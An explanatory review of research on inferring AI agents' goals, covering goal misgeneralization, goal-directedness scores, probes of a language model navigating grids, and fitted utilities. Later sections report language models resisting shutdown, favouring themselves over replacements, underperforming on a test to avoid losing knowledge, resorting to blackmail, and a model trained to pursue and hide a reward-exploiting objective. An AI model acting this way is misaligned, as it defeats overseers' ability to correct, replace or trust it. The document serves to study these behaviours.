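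Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is largest. The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse many mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's loss could then be as high as 1. They prove that an agent within some margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret will also be within that margin of the best score on any mix of the available levels. For this to work, the adversary must have access to levels that separate the goals, and the reward in those levels must be correct.

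In their experiments, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization in two of three games until about 10% of the levels separated the goals, and in the third until about 1% did. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest combination, which used exact knowledge of the best possible score, did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. Developers without that knowledge have to estimate the best score, and one method that did so performed worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests.

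Developers can sometimes spot the problem by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. The agent had learned to cross a grid in which the target and some lava never moved. The tree showed that it had not learned the general task of reaching the target, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the target or the lava. Retraining it in randomised grids fixed this. By Langosco and colleagues' standard, getting stuck looks more like a failure of capability than a wrong goal. The example therefore shows that reading a policy can reveal a shortcut, but not necessarily a wrong goal that the agent pursues competently.

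### Predicting the goal from the training history

When several goals fit the training levels, the way a network learns makes some more likely than others. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some on one object and others on two in succession. They tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects. For 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. So the agents chose fairly consistently in these unfamiliar mazes, though nothing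 in their training required them to.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these choices from an agent's training history. In the simplest case, training on one object raises the value of others in proportion to how similar they are to it. Suppose a shared shape counts for 3 and a shared colour for 1, and training on a red cross raises its value to 4. A blue cross is then worth 3 and a red ring is worth 1. Under softmax choice, the agent picks the blue cross about seven times as often as the red ring, although it has never trained on either.

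Brown and Young's full model did better than the simpler ones they compared it with, including one based only on the last stage of training. Agents that trained on a second object often kept some of their preference for features of the first. Two agents could therefore have the same final training task and do equally well at it, yet choose differently in a new maze. Brown and Young used one type of network in one type of maze and trained each agent only once, so the ranking of shapes and colours may not hold for other systems.

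## A language model walking through a grid to a target

The agents in CoinRun and the cheese mazes had to learn a goal from rewards, because nobody could tell them one. Researchers can tell a language model its goal in a sentence, but they still have to find out whether the model pursues that goal and whether it pursues anything else. One approach is to score how much better a proposed goal predicts the agent's actions than the assumption that it acts at random.

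### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their version of this score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Imagine a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be at either end, and the mouse can smell which. It makes one move, and 80% of the time it goes towards the cheese. The proposed goal gives it 1 point for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Under softmax choice,

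P(towards the cheese) = exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β))

Here β measures how reliably the mouse acts on the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost always goes to the cheese. The value that best fits this mouse is β = log 2, which gives 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8. MEG is the average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this best-fitting model, minus the average under random movement:

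(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. The measure's name comes from its model of the mouse, the softmax policy, which is the most random (has the highest entropy) of all the policies that get the cheese equally often. Modeling the mouse this way therefore assumes the least about it beyond the goal.

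MEG is therefore the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio that compares the goal with random movement. If the mouse makes 100 moves, 80 of them towards the cheese, its score is 0.19, and the record of its moves is about 235 million times as probable under the goal as under random movement. This is overwhelming evidence that the mouse's moves depend on where the cheese is, but it does not show that the mouse wants cheese. A mouse looking for something yellow would get the same score if the cheese were always yellow.

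A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that multiplying the score by the sign of the agent's performance would fix this, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. They also prove that MEG cannot distinguish some means from ends. Suppose the cheese is always at the right-hand end, so the square the mouse reaches determines whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then scores at least as high for some goal about squares as for any goal about cheese. This result does not apply when the cheese is equally likely to be at either end, because the mouse then heads for different squares at different times, and no goal about squares alone predicts its moves better than chance.

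When an agent's goal is unknown, an observer can search many utility functions for the one with the highest score, but that function may not be the agent's goal. MacDermott and colleagues demonstrate this in Cliff World, a small grid in which an agent heads for the far corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. They enlarged the rewarded area from one square to as many as four and calculated the optimal policy each time. As the task became easier, the score for the actual reward fell, since more policies do well on an easy task by luck, but the score for the best goal found by the search stayed high. The optimal policy goes to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicts it better than the reward that produced it.

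The search over utility functions also needs limits. If the utility function can depend on the actions themselves, every policy that never varies its actions gets the maximum score, for much the same reason that the log-policy reward fits any policy. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. A grid avoids this problem because the model's words move something, and researchers can score where it goes.

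### GPT-OSS-20B and the shortest route

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues ran such an experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model whose weights OpenAI has published. At each turn the model received a text map, with A for its position, G for the goal, # for walls and an underscore for open space. The prompt asked it to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it replied with one move.

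In early trials the researchers hid distant squares from the model, and it retraced its steps and headed into known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, did the same. These failures could have come as easily from a lack of skill as from not having the target as a goal, so the researchers dropped this version and showed the model the whole map instead.

The main test used 300 random grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with six wall densities. The model made ten attempts at each grid. Arghal and colleagues found the shortest routes with a standard search algorithm and counted a move as optimal if it lay on any of them. In grids with no inner walls, all of the model's moves were optimal, but the share fell to 67% in the densest mazes. It also fell with grid size, from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest. One would expect these results from a model that is trying to reach the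 target but plans long, winding routes less reliably.

They then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the target, none of which changes the length of the shortest route. Neither success nor accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount, and all the measured effects were small.

This test may miss a directional habit, such as a tendency to move right. A model with that habit would do better on some grids and worse on their mirror images, but if the original grids were not biased toward one direction, the gains and losses would cancel out across all 300 pairs. The perfect record in open grids is better evidence against such a habit, provided that the targets lay in various directions.

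In all these grids, the model was prompted to go to the target square, which was marked G. The results therefore fit both a model that follows the instruction and one that heads for anything labelled as a goal. A researcher could tell these apart by leaving G on the map and asking the model to go to a square marked with another letter.

### A key with nothing to unlock

Arghal and colleagues tested one possible rival to the target, a key, in three further kinds of grid. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the target, and the model had to collect the key to open it. In the second, they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. In the third, two equally short routes led to the target, and a useless key lay on one of them. They also ran matched control grids for the third kind, without the key.

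| | Key opens a door | Useless key, no door | Two routes, key on one | Two routes, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Took the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

When the grid contained a useless key, the model took it in 17% of runs, though its success rate alone showed almost nothing wrong. Fewer than 3% of all its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. The goal "reach the target by the shortest route" doesn't predict the direction of these moves.

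The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong moves would have gone towards the key by chance. If the key lay in a side passage, nearly any wrong turn into that passage would count as a move towards the key. Running the same grids without the key and counting the moves towards the square where it had been would give this baseline.

The control in the two-route experiment leaves a similar gap. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs, which would be clear evidence of attraction if it otherwise chose each route half the time. But Arghal and colleagues do not report how often it took the same route in the control grids. If it did so 60% of the time anyway, perhaps because it tends to try one direction first, the key had little effect. They do report that the paths with and without the key overlapped by only 66% on average, but the model's choices involve chance, and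 two runs that pick between two routes at random will take different ones half the time. Chance could also easily produce the fall in success from 75.5% to 71.4% in a sample of this size.

If the attraction is real, the model may value keys in addition to reaching the target, as the maze mouse seemed to be drawn to both the cheese and the corner. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned from its training text to associate keys with progress, as in video games, and does not always suppress the association. The wording of the task could also explain the behavior. The prompt for these grids explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that treated this as part of its instructions, or failed to detect that there was no door, might fetch the key in order to reach the target.

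These explanations predict different responses to changes that the researchers did not try. If the prompt is responsible, the detours should stop when the prompt says that the key has no use. If the association with games is responsible, the detours should become rarer when the key is replaced by a lamp that follows the same rules. Moving the key further from the route would show how many extra squares the model will walk to reach it. If the model walked six extra squares for a key that the prompt had said was useless, its behavior would be hard to describe without a second goal, whatever in its training had produced that goal.

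### Reading positions and plans from activations

Some of the model's wrong turns might be sensible given a mistaken picture of the grid. To look for that picture, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. They recorded activations just before and just after the model wrote its reasoning. From these activations, the probes predicted whether the square at each pair of coordinates held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

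A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% at best. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, classified 39.1% correctly on the same grids. The probe with the hidden layer found the agent and the target more reliably than the walls, but it often labelled several neighbouring squares as the target. Its single best guess was on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%.

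Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers infer that many failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

The reverse comparison weakens this inference. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right in the real grid, depending on the grid's size. Overall, the real grid predicted the moves slightly better than the decoded map did. If the map accurately recorded the model's beliefs, it should have predicted them at least as well. The map probably contains the probe's errors as well as the model's.

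A second kind of probe tried to decode the next ten moves from the same activations. It predicted all ten at once, so it could not construct a plan by basing each move on the ones it had already predicted. The probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model's reasoning, compared with 41.5% using those from before it and 25% for random guessing. The activations from before the reasoning were more useful for predicting longer sequences. With them, the probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

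Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat because routes contain straight stretches. Suppose 70% of moves repeat the one before. A probe that predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and then repeated that prediction would get five moves in a row right about 10% of the time (0.415 × 0.7^4). The first-move result is good evidence that the activations carry information about the model's next move, but the evidence for a plan several moves long is much weaker.

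### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the network never uses. The map is in the prompt, so traces of it could remain in the activations without affecting the next move. Even if the model uses the position of G, this does not show that its goal is to reach G, because a model instructed to stay away from G would also need to track where G is.

To test whether the decoded information drives the moves, a researcher has to change it and watch what the model does. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which the agent or the target was in a different place, so that no move was optimal in both. They then copied activations from one grid into the model's processing of the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the predicted move in 456 attempts. Copying them at every layer did change it, either at the characters that describe the grid or just before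 the answer. In other pairs, where the same move was optimal in both grids, the predicted move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

The change at every layer shows that the method can work, but it is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, because it replaces everything the model has computed at those points, including whatever the probes missed. A more informative experiment would change only the pattern that a probe decodes as the target's position. If the model then walked to the new square from several starting points, and random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, the decoded position would be helping to guide the model. The edits to the cheese channels in the maze agent came closer to this experiment. As with those edits, success would not show that the model has the goal of reaching the square.

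### Can anyone measure a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behavioural scores nor probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. One difficulty is that observers can always make a goal more specific. They also imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. The mouse can't get cheese whatever it does, so MEG gives it a score of zero whether it is searching or wandering. The score is also zero if the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

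A second mouse creates a different difficulty. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what each expects of the other. Methods exist for solving such games, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They object to probes because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and because part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be after cheese but represent only "something yellow". They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Linear and non-linear classifiers both did no better than chance.

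That experiment is weak evidence against the probes used on GPT-OSS-20B, which read the activations of a single network. Xu and Rivera had more success with activations from several versions of the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some versions to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in a set of maths solutions and others to predict one random token in each solution. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds apart could still do so, with some noise, for versions trained on different maths problems. Training can therefore leave a trace that is recognisable across networks, but this trace only shows how densely the training rewarded the model. It does not show what the model is trying to achieve.

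Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept the best reply, which is that such measures can be useful tools even if goals are elusive in theory, provided researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. A defender can add that once researchers have fixed the candidate goals, the planner and the environment, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same score. The score depends on the list of candidates, but so does any comparison of hypotheses. MacDermott and colleagues claim only that MEG measures the evidence a chosen set of variables provides, and an interpretivist about goals could accept all of this.

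Changing the setting also resolves several of the difficult cases. For example, an observer can put cheese in the empty grid or remove the second mouse. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a comparison of controllers for walking robots. A fixed rhythm that ignored the robot's sensors was competitive with trained controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers got much worse while the fixed rhythm performed as before, a difference the benchmark scores had not shown.

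### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

Good predictions have also led to bolder claims about what language models value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices:

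P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1 and y a mean of 0, each with variance 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the same procedure with seven newer models, where the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in language models. They calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

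Critics replied that the answers depend on how the questions are framed. Mazeika and colleagues had translated the questions, relabelled the options and swapped phrases such as "do you prefer" and "would you select", and the utilities stayed highly correlated. But when a critic reworded the question more substantially, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker.

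Both findings can be true, because an exchange rate magnifies small differences in utility. Mazeika and colleagues model the utility of saving N lives in a country as a × ln N + b. Suppose a is 0.2 for two countries and b is 0.46 higher for the first. One life in the first is then worth exp(0.46/0.2), or about 10, in the second. If rewording halves the difference in b, the rate drops to about 3. But that is a change of only 0.23 on a utility scale roughly six points wide, which would hardly affect a correlation across hundreds of outcomes.

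A single utility function may also be the wrong way to model an agent's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models, including GPT-OSS-20B, whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Across the models and tasks, such inconsistencies were too large to be explained by any single ranking with random noise, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted held-out choices better. But GPT-OSS-20B also needed about two rankings to explain its answers about which isotope has the longer half-life, so needing several rankings doesn't necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values.

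Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted utilities matter outside the questionnaire. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the winning entry would bring about some outcome. Each comparison paired an entry whose outcome ranked high in that model's own fitted utilities with one whose outcome ranked low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the entry with the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have written better, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The outcomes did have some effect, since entries that would benefit a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no cause attached.

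The models may have doubted that the prize was real, or their training may have taught them to work equally hard for any acceptable cause. In either case, a model could have preferences that this test misses. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in economic games, using only the last round so that planning ahead could not affect the choice. Preferences fitted to the models' answers mispredicted the outcomes of their play, most consistently how much money they kept for themselves.

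## Language models that resisted being shut down

In Zhou and Ackerman's tests, the preferences that models reported made no measurable difference to how well the models worked. In other experiments, some language models that were given a simple task interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down, though nobody had asked them to. A model with the goal of surviving might do this, but so might one whose only goal was to finish its task, or one that had misread its instructions.

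### Three explanations and three tests

The models were working through a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Gerson and Aditya list three plausible causes of the resistance in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. A model with a drive for self-preservation would resist whatever its task was. A model with a drive to finish its task would resist because shutdown would stop it from submitting its answers. A confused model would accept shutdown if it were clear that this mattered most to the user, but might resist because the user had also told it to finish the problems.

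The table gives the predictions of each explanation under three changes to the experiment.

| Explanation | Instructions say shutdown comes first | Task is already complete | Shutdown does not affect the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Resists, unless obedience outweighs the drive | Resists, unless obedience outweighs the drive | Resists, unless obedience outweighs the drive |
| Wish to finish the task | Resists, unless obedience outweighs the wish | Complies | Complies |
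| Confusion over priorities | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Run in the maths experiment? | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |

Of these changes, only clarifying the instructions could show whether the model resisted because it was trying to finish the task or because it was confused. The other two test for self-preservation, because they leave the model with nothing but itself to protect. Experimenters could keep a shutdown from affecting the task by, for example, telling the model that another copy will submit its answers.

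### Gemini 2.5 Pro with clearer instructions

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran its own version of the experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials in each condition. It repeated three of the conditions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with 500 trials each. The table gives the share of trials in which the model complied.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
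| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% | – |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% | – |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model submits its answers | 100% | 100% |

The team counted a trial as compliance only if the model's next action was to ask for the next problem. Trials in which the model first tried to submit its answers early did not count, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93%.

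The rise from 84% to 100% came from new instructions that both set the priority and told Gemini to keep requesting the next problem. The team added the second instruction because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been mistaken attempts to comply.

The last row is the best evidence against self-preservation as the main cause. The team went back to the original instructions, with no statement about priority, but moved the shutdown to the end, when no task was left unfinished. A model trying to preserve itself would have had as much reason to resist as before, yet all three models complied every time. Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials, so its true rate of resistance in this condition is probably below 0.3%.

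The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour in this environment. It did not rule out that the models might mildly prefer to stay switched on, and it accepted that resistance might reappear if the experiment were modified.

### Thirteen models and an exception

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports their resistance rates for the three most capable models, all released in 2025, but gives the later steps only for Grok 4.

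| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about allowing shutdown | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

For GPT-5 and o3, a plain request in the user's message removed nearly all the resistance. Grok 4 still resisted in two thirds of trials after the instructions directly addressed the conflict. Confusion over priorities explains that result poorly. A strong wish to finish the task, a drive to survive, or a belief that the shutdown was part of the puzzle would each explain it better. The DeepMind team saw perfect compliance after the task was complete, but it did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most.

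Schlatter and colleagues also varied where the instruction appeared. They found that models were consistently less likely to obey it in the system prompt than in the user's message. One might expect the opposite, since developers use the system prompt to give a model standing rules before the user's first message. Even when models were explicitly told not to interfere, resistance reached 97% in the worst case. That case probably involved the system prompt, since the highest rate Thorstad reports for a request in the user's message is 72%.

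The effect of placement does not by itself favour any of the three explanations. A confused model might give more weight to the user's request to solve the problems because that request comes later. A model with a drive to survive might also obey system prompts less readily, so the drive would show more in its behaviour.

Thorstad regards most of the results for the other twelve models as possible evidence against widespread shutdown resistance, and adds that the study used a single task in which nobody was at risk of harm. This reading is reasonable for GPT-5 and o3 when the user asks them to allow the shutdown. It fits the results less well when that instruction is in the system prompt, because a developer would normally put such a rule there.

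The two teams disagree less than you would think from their headline figures, because small differences in prompt wording account for at least part of the gap. When the DeepMind team tested an earlier set of clarified prompts from Schlatter and colleagues' project in its own environment, they worked less well than the DeepMind team's prompts.

### An instruction can outweigh a drive

If a clear instruction stops a model from resisting shutdown, the instruction may have cleared up a misunderstanding. Or it may have given the model a reason to comply that outweighed a drive for self-preservation without removing it.

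A simple calculation shows how hard these are to tell apart. Suppose a model uses softmax choice, and let s be the pull of self-preservation, t the pull of the unfinished task, and o the pull of the instruction to allow shutdown:

P(resist) = exp(s + t) / (exp(s + t) + exp(o))

Model A has a drive to survive and a wish to finish, while model B has only the wish to finish. In made-up numbers, a plain instruction has a pull of 7 and a clear one has a pull of 16.

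| | s | t | Plain instruction | Clear instruction | Plain instruction, task complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 95% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Model B | 0 | 10 | 95% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Clarifying the instruction has the same effect on both models, so the fall from 95% to almost nothing is not evidence about s. Finishing the task first sets t to zero, which makes their behavior differ. The DeepMind team saw perfect compliance in that condition, which counts against a drive as strong as A's but doesn't rule out a weak one. A model with s at 1 would resist in about 0.25% of trials and would have roughly an 8% chance of never resisting in 1,000 trials.

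An agent cannot pursue a goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Critics of the DeepMind study argued that Gemini may have followed this reasoning but given more weight to the explicit instruction to allow shutdown. They added that developers can forbid a model to resist shutdown but cannot list in advance every other unwanted action that would help it reach its goal.

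The investigators replied by distinguishing two kinds of self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because, in that situation, being shut down would stop its current task. In the general kind, a model tries to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, whatever its task. They argued that obedience and the narrow kind account for all their results. The general kind might also be present, but the experiment gives no additional reason to think so. They think the difference matters in practice because a developer can limit a goal that comes from the prompt within that same prompt, but such a limit might not work on a goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next.

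The critics were still worried, since a model could work out afresh in every conversation that staying switched on would help. That is a serious concern even if the model has no lasting wish to survive. But the investigators seem to be right about which goal the models had. A model that protects only its current task would produce all the same results, so they don't favour a general drive to survive over that simpler explanation.

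### Changing the consequences

Another way to look for a drive is to keep the instructions the same and change what the model stands to lose. The DeepMind team told the models that a newer system would replace them, but only alongside the clear instruction, where a modest drive would be hard to detect. In the calculation above, adding 1 to s raises a resistance rate of 0.2% only to 0.7%, but would raise a rate of 16% to about 34%. Gemini failed to comply in 16% of trials under the weaker instruction, so the threat of replacement would have been more informative in that condition.

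This kind of test has added evidence to a dispute about another behaviour, scoring low on an arithmetic test. Gerson and Aditya gave models the test and a document warning that developers would not deploy any model that scored above 50% and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of trials, and o3 did so in about 32%, although R1, at least, could have scored nearly 100%. R1's reasoning suggested that it took the document as a request to do badly. When Gerson and Aditya made the user's intent clearer, without telling the models to do well, R1's rate of low scores fell to between 4% and 7%, and o3's fell to zero. They concluded that confusion fully explained both models' low scores.

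In a companion piece, *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson call changes to the prompt or environment their most effective way to check a hypothesis about motive, but warn that it can be hard to know what a given change has altered. In the discussion of the piece, a researcher from an earlier study of o3 objected that removing a behaviour with such a change does not show that confusion caused it.

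The earlier study had also varied the consequences, and o3 underperformed to a statistically significant degree only when they involved deployment or losing knowledge. It did so under many different wordings, including some without the sentence that had seemed to confuse R1. Aditya and Gerson accepted that these results answered their objection and regretted how strongly they had worded their conclusion about o3. The critic claimed only that avoiding the consequences explained some of o3's behaviour. Two well-chosen clarifications had therefore removed the behaviour completely but still given a misleading picture of its cause.

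*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to the test missing from the table, in which shutdown does not affect the task. It tested ten models on seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcut meant overriding a shutdown control in some tasks and something like taking money from another team's budget in others. Overall, the models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 trials.

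Two of the conditions permitted the shortcut and differed only in whether it helped with the task. The models took it in about 8% of trials when it helped and about 0.5% when it did not. In conditions that forbade the shortcut, its use rose from about 2% to 18% when the researchers blocked the official procedure. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, and adding what the researchers call existential framing made almost none.

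A model that protects its task would behave this way. The results are weaker evidence against a survival drive, because they pool all seven tasks and only some of those involve shutdown. Even in those, the shutdown would stop a training run or a machine, and a model that wanted to survive might not see that as a threat to itself.

### Models asked to approve their own replacement

A model's obedience can hide a drive only when the model has been given an instruction. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models for recommendations instead of giving them instructions. Each of 1,000 scenarios compared a system already in use with a replacement whose average test score was up to 5 points higher. A model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The paper measures bias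 as the share of scenarios in which the model both times recommended the system whose role it had been given.

Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast scored 77.7%, GPT-5.2 Chat 61.3%, GPT-5.1 Chat 20.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.5%. Explicitly instructing the models to accept replacement reduced the bias but did not always remove it. The rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% for the standard version of Qwen3-30B and from 33.2% to 3.2% for the reasoning version.

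These figures are harder to explain as a wish to finish a task, but they may reflect role-play. A model may take the side of whatever system the prompt tells it to be, as a lawyer argues for whichever client hires them. Migliarini and colleagues also had the models judge the scenarios as outsiders. The models' verdicts as outsiders agreed much more with their verdicts as the replacement than with their verdicts as the system in use. That suggests a particular reluctance to be replaced. However, the replacement really was better, so a model arguing for it would often agree with a neutral judge anyway.

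A researcher could separate the two accounts by giving the model the role of an engineer who looks after the old system and will keep the job either way. If the model defended the old system just as often, its bias would have little to do with its own survival. A low bias score also doesn't prove that a model weighs the evidence well. Under its own name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores than its own. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure records choices but not the motives behind them.

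### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can look there for evidence of their motives. The DeepMind team read what Gemini wrote after it learned of the shutdown. In every trial where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those trials, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. Without the advance instruction, it raised this possibility in 33% of the trials where it failed to comply.

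The team formed its hypothesis from this reasoning, then tested it by changing the instructions. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on how to investigate suspicious behaviour in AI models, recommends the same two steps, and looks for agreement between independent experiments because nobody knows the true motive. Researchers who train a model to have a hidden objective can check a conclusion directly, since they know what the objective is.

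Written reasoning needs this kind of check because it can leave out what influenced a model's answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. On 40 questions, the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each of these questions, they found a written argument that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and had the model continue these arguments from different points. The more of an argument they kept, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, because the hint had influenced many small steps in the argument.

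The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that matter most. Aditya and Gerson studied Kimi K2.5 in a scenario where it sometimes disclosed that a company's product served mass surveillance. Removing the ethical content from the scenario had by far the largest effect, cutting disclosure from 65% to 35%. Yet the model gave many justifications at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often.

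Macar and colleagues tested how much a model's statements about survival affect what it does, using a scenario in which a model facing replacement may resort to blackmail. They collected 20 written arguments that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. For each sentence, they went back to the point where it appeared and had the model write the rest again 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the model's survival came first, were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The change was a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, where 0.002 is about the same as blackmail going from 50% to 53%. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence.

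Macar and colleagues infer that self-preservation does not meaningfully drive the blackmail, but the experiment shows only that writing those sentences had little effect. The threat of replacement was still in the prompt after the sentences were removed, and a model could respond to that threat without mentioning it. The same caution applies to Gemini's remarks about finishing its maths problems, even though they fit the task explanation well. Rewriting Gemini's reasoning without those remarks would show whether they influenced its decision. The result of moving the shutdown to the end of the task is still the better evidence of why Gemini resisted.

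## A language model trained to have a hidden objective

Gemini's true motive is unknown, but in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective they chose. They then asked teams of researchers who did not know the objective to find it.

### An objective built from 52 biases

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models have flaws, and a language model can raise its score by exploiting them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws, or biases. Their fictional reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend a film, and lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting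 these biases.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe the training and repeat it on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Marks and colleagues first taught their model about the biases using synthetic documents that presented them as research findings. They then trained it on answers written under special instructions, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen its habits of exploiting the biases and hiding its objective.

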